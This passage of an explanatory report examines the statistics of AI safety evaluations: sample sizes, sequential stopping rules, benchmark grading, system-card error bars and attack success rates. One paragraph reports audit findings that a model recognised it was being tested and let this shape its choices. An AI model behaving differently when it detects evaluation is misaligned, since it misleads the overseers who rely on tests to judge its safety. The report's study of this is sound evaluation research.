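The number of questions needed depends on how many comparisons the leaderboard is meant to support. Correcting for the nine neighbouring pairs on MMLU-Pro still leaves four pairs unresolved. Ten models form 45 pairs, and correcting for all of them multiplies the number of questions needed by 2.14. Separating the fifth and sixth models would then take about 12,400 questions, slightly more than the test has, so they would become a fifth unresolved pair.

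A leaderboard can also show uncertainty by giving each model a **rank set**, the set of ranks consistent with the data. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from October 2026, when the top model's rank set on the mathematics leaderboard of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) ran from 1 to 29.

### Stopping when the result looks clear

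Testers can save money by checking the results as they come in and stopping once one model seems safer. With an ordinary significance test, each check adds another chance of finding a false difference by luck. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times during the test. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

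Their own method keeps the error rate at 5% however often the tester looks. It tests whether Model Y is less safe than Model X through a series of imaginary bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes a fixed share of the money, say half, on each prompt. If only Model Y violates the policy, the money grows by half. If only Model X does, it shrinks by half, and otherwise it stays the same. If the models are equally safe, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever has 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop as soon as the money reaches 20 units.

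In the example with 500 prompts, 15 wins and 5 losses give the gambler 1.5¹⁵ × 0.5⁵, or 13.7 units. This is not enough to stop, although McNemar's test on the same data was significant. With twice as many prompts and the same proportions, the gambler would have 187 units. Kotawala similarly found that a related method took about twice as many questions as a fixed-size test and left five of the nine MMLU-Pro pairs unresolved instead of four.

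The saving comes from pairs with large gaps, which reach the threshold early. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, November 2026), a paper mostly from Google Research, combines this kind of test with a sorting algorithm that decides which two models to compare next. For each pair, a language model picks prompts on which people are likely to prefer one response clearly. People then judge the responses, and the comparison stops when the evidence for either model reaches the threshold. The calculation reweights the judgments so that the choice of prompts does not bias the result.

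The method used about 7% to 22% of the available judgments on three sets of preference data, each covering 17 to 46 models. People made the judgments in two of the sets, and an AI model made them in the third. The method's rankings agreed with the recorded preferences almost as often as rankings from all the data did (61.0% of the time compared with 62.6% on the largest set).

The guarantee for a single pair is weaker than one for the whole ranking. With 46 models there are 1,035 pairs, and to keep the total risk at 5%, the tester has to divide it among them. The number of judgments needed grows with the logarithm of 1 over the permitted error, so if the risk is divided equally, each comparison needs about 3.3 times as many judgments. In the experiments on single pairs, the method picked the right winner 86% to 97% of the time, depending on the data set. The lowest figure comes from the set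 with fewer than 100 judgments per pair, where many comparisons probably ran out of data before reaching the threshold.

A test of violation rates would save less, because much of the saving comes from skipping pairs of models, and a violation label already counts towards every comparison involving its model. The tester can still save by dropping models, which Khosravi and Huo's method permits without raising the error rate. Once a model is certain to be outside the three safest, a buyer interested only in those three can stop testing it. The tester has to fix the list of models in advance and, if the prompt set is fixed, run the prompts in random order.

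Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, instead let the tester check the results after each complete run of a fixed benchmark. They ran ten models 20 times on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In 9 of the 20 runs, the ranking differed from the one based on all runs, always because the same three closely matched models changed order. After two runs, their method had settled the order of 41 of the 45 pairs of models. These conclusions apply only to the questions in the benchmark, since repeated runs cannot show how the models would rank on new ones.

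## Published safety evaluations: sample sizes and error bars in practice

Published safety evaluations use anywhere from a few hundred to 12,000 responses per model. Some use so many that sampling error is small compared with the judge's errors, while others use too few to rank models unless their violation rates are very different.

### AILuminate: 12,000 prompts and five grades

MLCommons commissioned 24,000 prompts for AILuminate v1.0. Half are for practice, and the other half form a confidential official test with 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards. The grade mostly depends on a reference rate. To set it, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the higher of their two violation rates. Ghosh and colleagues define the grades as follows (the last column assumes a reference rate of 4%):

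| Grade | Measured rate | Violations in 12,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% | 0 to 12 |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | 13 to 240 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 241 to 719 |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 720 to 1,439 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 1,440 or more |

With 12,000 independent responses, a rate of 4% has a standard error of 0.18 percentage points. Suppose a system's true rate is 1.4 times the reference rate, which should earn a Good. If the judge never errs, sampling noise would lower its overall grade to Fair about 12% of the time. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, using 1,000 responses, and the same system would get a Fair on a hazard about 37% of the time. An Excellent for one hazard allows at most one violation in 1,000 responses. A system with a true rate of 0.2%,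 twice the limit, would get an Excellent 41% of the time for a single hazard and 0.5% of the time overall. The real risks of a wrong grade are probably somewhat higher, because suppliers could write some prompts as variants of others.

Ghosh and colleagues consider judge error the largest source of uncertainty. They use the judge's false-safe and false-unsafe rates to calculate an upper and a lower bound for each score, so more prompts would not narrow the error band. They show the band in a chart but don't give its width as a number, and they warn that it can span several grades.

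AILuminate's developers tuned its judge to miss few violations, so it raises many false alarms. They argue that the reference systems' scores have the same bias, which substantially reduces the effect on grades. But a shared false positive rate cancels only when one violation rate is subtracted from another, and AILuminate divides them. If Judge A from earlier labelled the responses, a reference system with a true rate of 4% would have a measured rate of 17.0%. A system with a true rate of 12%, which should be graded Poor, would measure 21.9%, or 1.29 times the reference, and get a Good. A system with no violations would measure 14.5%, or 0.85 times the reference, and also get a Good. AILuminate's judge may be much better than Judge A, but any false alarms push grades towards the middle.

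### The jailbreak benchmark: 24 prompts per hazard

MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark of October 2026 has far fewer prompts: 264, with 24 for each of 11 hazards. Eight systems answered them first in plain form and then rewritten as jailbreaks, which are designed to get past a model's safeguards. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, the judges labelled 11.08% of the responses to plain prompts and 18.65% of the responses to jailbreaks as violations.

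Each system's baseline rate comes from 264 responses, so a rate of 11% has a standard error of 1.9 points. The grades are the same as AILuminate's, with a limit of 0.1% for Excellent, so a system must have zero violations on the plain prompts to earn that grade. By the rule of three, a system with no violations in 264 responses could have a true rate as high as 1.1%, which is 11 times the limit.

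To validate the judges, MLCommons had people label 859 responses. Nine reviewers independently labelled the first 40, with agreement of 0.88 on the final label, and a single reviewer labelled the rest. The judges' TPR of 0.84 and FPR of 0.38, given earlier, were measured against these labels.

These error rates cannot hold for the benchmark itself, because when J is positive the long-run measured rate is never below the FPR, and both measured rates are far below 38%. The judges must have had a lower FPR on the benchmark's responses than on the human-labelled ones, which came from only 15 seed prompts and may have been harder to label. To correct the published rates, a tester would need trusted labels for a sample of the benchmark's own responses.

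MLCommons warns against treating the rates as precise estimates, but considers the judges stable enough for relative grades. It describes the release as a design study, meant to find out how much each part of the test contributes to the error, and plans to add more plain prompts.

### Do 3 and 7 violations settle an order?

The two lowest baseline rates in the benchmark are 1.56% for violent crimes and 3.65% for indiscriminate weapons. Eight systems each answered 24 prompts per hazard, so these rates correspond to 3 and 7 violations out of 192 responses. These rates are for two hazards across all systems, but the calculation would be the same for two models with 192 responses each.

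The difference is 2.1 points, with a standard error of 1.6 points and a p-value of 0.20. With so few violations, an exact test is more reliable. If the two true rates were equal, the ten violations would split at least as unevenly as 7 to 3 about 34% of the time. With a uniform prior, the probability that the true rate for violent crimes is lower is about 89%.

Even 89% is too high, because eight systems answered each prompt, so the 192 responses are not independent. With a correlation of 0.1 between responses to the same prompt, the probability falls to about 80%. The whole difference could also have come from a judge whose false positive rate was 2 percentage points higher for weapons.

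The data therefore favour one ranking but do not establish it. To detect a difference of this size with 80% power, MLCommons would need about 910 independent responses per hazard.

### What system cards report

In its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reports harmless responses to 98.76% ± 0.29% of harmful requests overall, 98.45% ± 0.46% with standard thinking and 99.06% ± 0.36% with extended thinking. If the error bars are standard errors, the standard error formula for a proportion implies about 720 independent responses in each mode. If they are 95% margins of error, it implies about 2,770.

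The distinction determines whether the two modes differ. The gap between them is 0.61 points. If the error bars are standard errors, the gap is 1.04 standard errors, which is well within the noise. If they are 95% margins, it is 2.05 standard errors, which is just significant. (Both calculations ignore any gain from using the same prompts in both modes.)

The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview shows a larger gap. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of part of that card, reports a harmless-response rate of 97.84% for the model, 1.4 points below Claude Opus 4.6. If each model gave 1,440 responses, the smaller of the two totals that the Opus 4.1 error bars imply, this gap would be about three standard errors. The summary also lists changes to the test categories since earlier cards, so neither rate is comparable with the one for Opus 4.1.

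In its autumn 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic summarises its standard safety test results as mixed compared with Mythos 5. A reader needs the rates, sample sizes and error bars to tell whether such a summary reflects more than noise.

The GPT-6 Astra card from September 2026 includes 95% confidence intervals for its tests with a fixed set of jailbreaks. OpenAI also notes that Astra's lower score on hateful image requests is not statistically significant. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts in its description of these tests. It warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones because policies, judges and datasets change.

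Some published rates are so close that few evaluations could tell them apart. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 recognised a test and let this shape its choices. The shares for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. Telling 43% from 36% with 80% power takes about 760 independent transcripts per model, while telling 36% from 35% takes about 36,000. These are not violation rates, but if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured violation rate will be too low at any sample size. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic's card for offering little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

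### When a small test is enough

Developers often compare models that differ enough for a small sample to detect the difference. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. About 25 independent prompts per model would give 80% power to detect that gap. On tests of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions try to redirect the model, Astra's defences succeeded 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Detecting that improvement with the same power would take about 240 attempts per model.

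Difficult prompts also make small tests more informative. OpenAI introduced its current production benchmarks because models were scoring near the maximum on the earlier ones. If harder prompts raise two models' violation rates from 4% and 6% to 20% and 30%, the sample needed to detect the difference with 80% power drops from 1,860 responses per model to about 290. Running old and new models on the same prompts reduces the required sample further.

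Practical limits are another reason to accept imperfect tests. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation of every response usually gives the best labels, but rejected it because it does not scale and its results are hard to repeat.

However, the way testers choose difficult prompts can bias the comparison. OpenAI's attackers wrote the fixed jailbreaks to defeat earlier GPT models, and the company says it therefore expected those models to score lower. Suppose an old and a new model each violate the policy on 5% of all prompts, and a tester keeps only the prompts on which the old model failed, then runs both models on them. If two responses by the old model to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.7, and a response by the old model and one by the new model have a correlation of 0.3, the old model will fail on 71.5% of the selected prompts and the new one on 33.5%. The models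 are equally safe overall, and adding more prompts chosen in the same way would make the false difference more statistically significant.

OpenAI took half of its jailbreak prompts from an attacker it had not used to train Astra. This tests whether Astra learned to resist attackers other than the one it was trained against. Older models are still at a disadvantage if the new attacker also wrote its prompts to defeat them.

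### When two attack success rates are comparable

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful, which makes it a violation rate for hostile prompts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give two conditions that together make comparing such rates meaningful. The long-run quantities behind the two rates must be comparable, and each rate must validly measure its quantity. They liken breaking the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another, which would be unfair however many patients took part.

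To define the long-run rate, the tester has to specify what counts as a successful attack, which population of harmful requests the prompts represent, and what the attacker knows and is allowed to do. Two studies that differ on any of these may report different rates for the same model.

After running the jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons discovered that one of the eight systems had helped generate the prompts for one of the 11 attacks, so this attack may have been unusually effective against it. MLCommons calculated how much this could affect the system's violation rate. If the system's overall rate under attack is R and the affected attack always succeeded, the average over the other ten attacks would be (11R − 1)/10, which is (1 − R)/10 lower than R. For a system with an overall rate of 30%, the correction could be as large as 7 percentage points. MLCommons kept the system in the results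 because even the largest possible correction would not change its grade.

Studies also define a successful attack differently, which MLCommons gives as one reason it could not reproduce some published attack success rates. Some studies count any response that is not an explicit refusal, others require a substantive attempt to answer, and others require the response to achieve the harmful goal. A model that often gives vague, useless answers would look unsafe under the loosest definition and safe under the strictest.

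The number of attempts can even reverse the order of two models. Some testers score one response per prompt, while others make several attempts and count the prompt as a failure if any of them succeeds. Suppose Model P has a 1% chance of a violation on every attempt at every prompt, and Model Q always violates the policy on 2% of prompts and never on the rest:

| Attempts per prompt | Model P | Model Q |
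|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 2% |

Model P is safer than Model Q against an attacker who tries once, but less safe against one who keeps trying, so the correct ranking depends on the number of attempts. Comparing Model P's violation rate after 100 attempts with Model Q's rate after one would mix the effect of the extra attempts with the difference between the models.

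Chouldechova and colleagues tested a model on 100 harmful prompts while varying its temperature, the setting that controls how random its responses are. The average success rate for single attempts hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the distribution of success rates across prompts changed greatly. Results from repeated attempts depend on that distribution, so readers can't predict them from a study that reports only the single-attempt average.

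Repeated attempts also increase the chance of a false alarm. If a judge has a false positive rate of 5% and makes independent errors, it will flag at least one of 20 harmless responses 64% of the time. A tester who used this judge both to select the worst of 20 responses and to score it would report a 64% success rate against a model that never broke the policy.

OpenAI tests Astra with adaptive attackers, who adjust their approach to the model's answers, and counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt. It plots the success rate against the number of attempts, so readers can compare models at the same number of attempts.

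### What a test without failures can establish

Kaur agrees with critics that many safety comparisons lack support, but rejects the conclusion that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. The value of a test with no violations depends on the rate in question and can be calculated in advance. Suppose a model's violation rate is either p, which is unacceptable, or r·p, which is acceptable. Finding no violations in n responses then multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by the ratio of the chances of that result in the two cases:

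((1 − p)/(1 − rp))^n.

To bring this factor down to a chosen value τ, the tester needs about −ln(τ)/(p(1 − r)) independent prompts. With r = 0.5, Kaur obtains these sample sizes:

| Reduction in the odds | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| By a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| By a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The reduction a tester should require depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unacceptable model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the model is equally likely to be either beforehand, a reduction by a factor of 100 is enough to justify release. The number of prompts needed also depends on r. If the acceptable rate is close to zero, the tester needs about half as many prompts as in the table, and if it is 90% of the unacceptable rate, about five times as many.

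More data therefore helps a lot at rates around 1% but much less for rare failures. A test of up to 100,000 prompts that finds no violations cannot halve the odds if the unacceptable rate is below about 0.0014%. For such failures, Kaur recommends that developers use other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

The formulas assume a fixed scoring rule, and a result of zero violations is hard to obtain with an ordinary judge. Even if a model is perfectly safe, a judge with a 1% false positive rate has only about a 0.5% chance of flagging none of its 520 responses. People would have to check the flagged responses before the tester could use these calculations.

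Kaur also claims that a test without violations can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. With 520 prompts and r = 0.5, this is true when the unacceptable rate is above 0.133%. But above about 0.267%, one violation in 520 responses is also evidence that the model is acceptable, since an unacceptable model would usually have produced more. At 1%, Kaur's main example, both results are therefore evidence that the model is acceptable.

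Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence per trial than a fixed benchmark. If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unacceptable by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence if unacceptable and acceptable models had violation rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. But a high attack success rate alone does not make a test informative. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure divides the odds by only 1.5. Kaur also warns testers to count the whole campaign as one trial, because the attacker adapts each prompt to the earlier responses.

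Kaur applied the calculations to eight existing test suites. At a violation rate of 1%, their power to detect a 50% reduction ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, which has 2,100 multiple-choice questions. Neither suite measures violations, and XSTest instead measures unnecessary refusals. HarmBench, which measures harmful responses, has 400 prompts and had 18.7% power. At a violation rate of 8%, half of the suites had adequate power. If a model produced no violations, seven of the eight suites were large enough to rule out a 1% rate, but none could rule out 0.1%. The violation rates are assumed, so the results describe what the suites could detect, not how safe any model is.

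Adding prompts also does not help if they differ from the requests the evaluation is meant to represent. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with 9,089 real user requests. On one measure, the average similarity was 0.18 among benchmark prompts but 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real requests. A low violation rate on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use without further assumptions. The benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, which the comparison did not include.

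### How often studies report their uncertainty

In a preliminary review of nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and 2025, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. It comes from the Claude 2 model card, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for that rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, but the card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is more relevant to users. Kaur proposes that developers publish the counts, the number of responses per prompt and the correlation between those responses, most of which they already have.

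Research papers have similar gaps. Anand searched for papers from 2024 to 2026 that used language-model judges and found 628, then drew a sample of 320. Of these, 227 compared AI systems with a judge, mostly on general quality and not on safety. A language model extracted the following details:

| Detail reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge model | 91.2% |
| Number of test items | 70.0% |
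| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the judge | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation ran more than once | 19.8% |

A human check gave a similar figure for repeated runs, 16.7%, so fewer than one paper in four reports them. The share that reports any uncertainty is less certain, and Anand gives a range of 46% to 67%. The audit also contains a reporting error, since the caption of its results table refers to 92 papers and the text says 227.

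The missing error bars matter because the claimed improvements are often small. Anand found 17 claimed improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points after conversion to a five-point range. With a single judge and the benchmark's full 80 items, Anand estimates that a difference must reach 0.54 points to be significant, and all 17 were smaller. This threshold accounts for how another judge might have scored the systems, so it could be lower for a paper that claims an improvement only according to its own judge. More items would barely reduce Anand's threshold, which is 0.63 points even with only 30 items.
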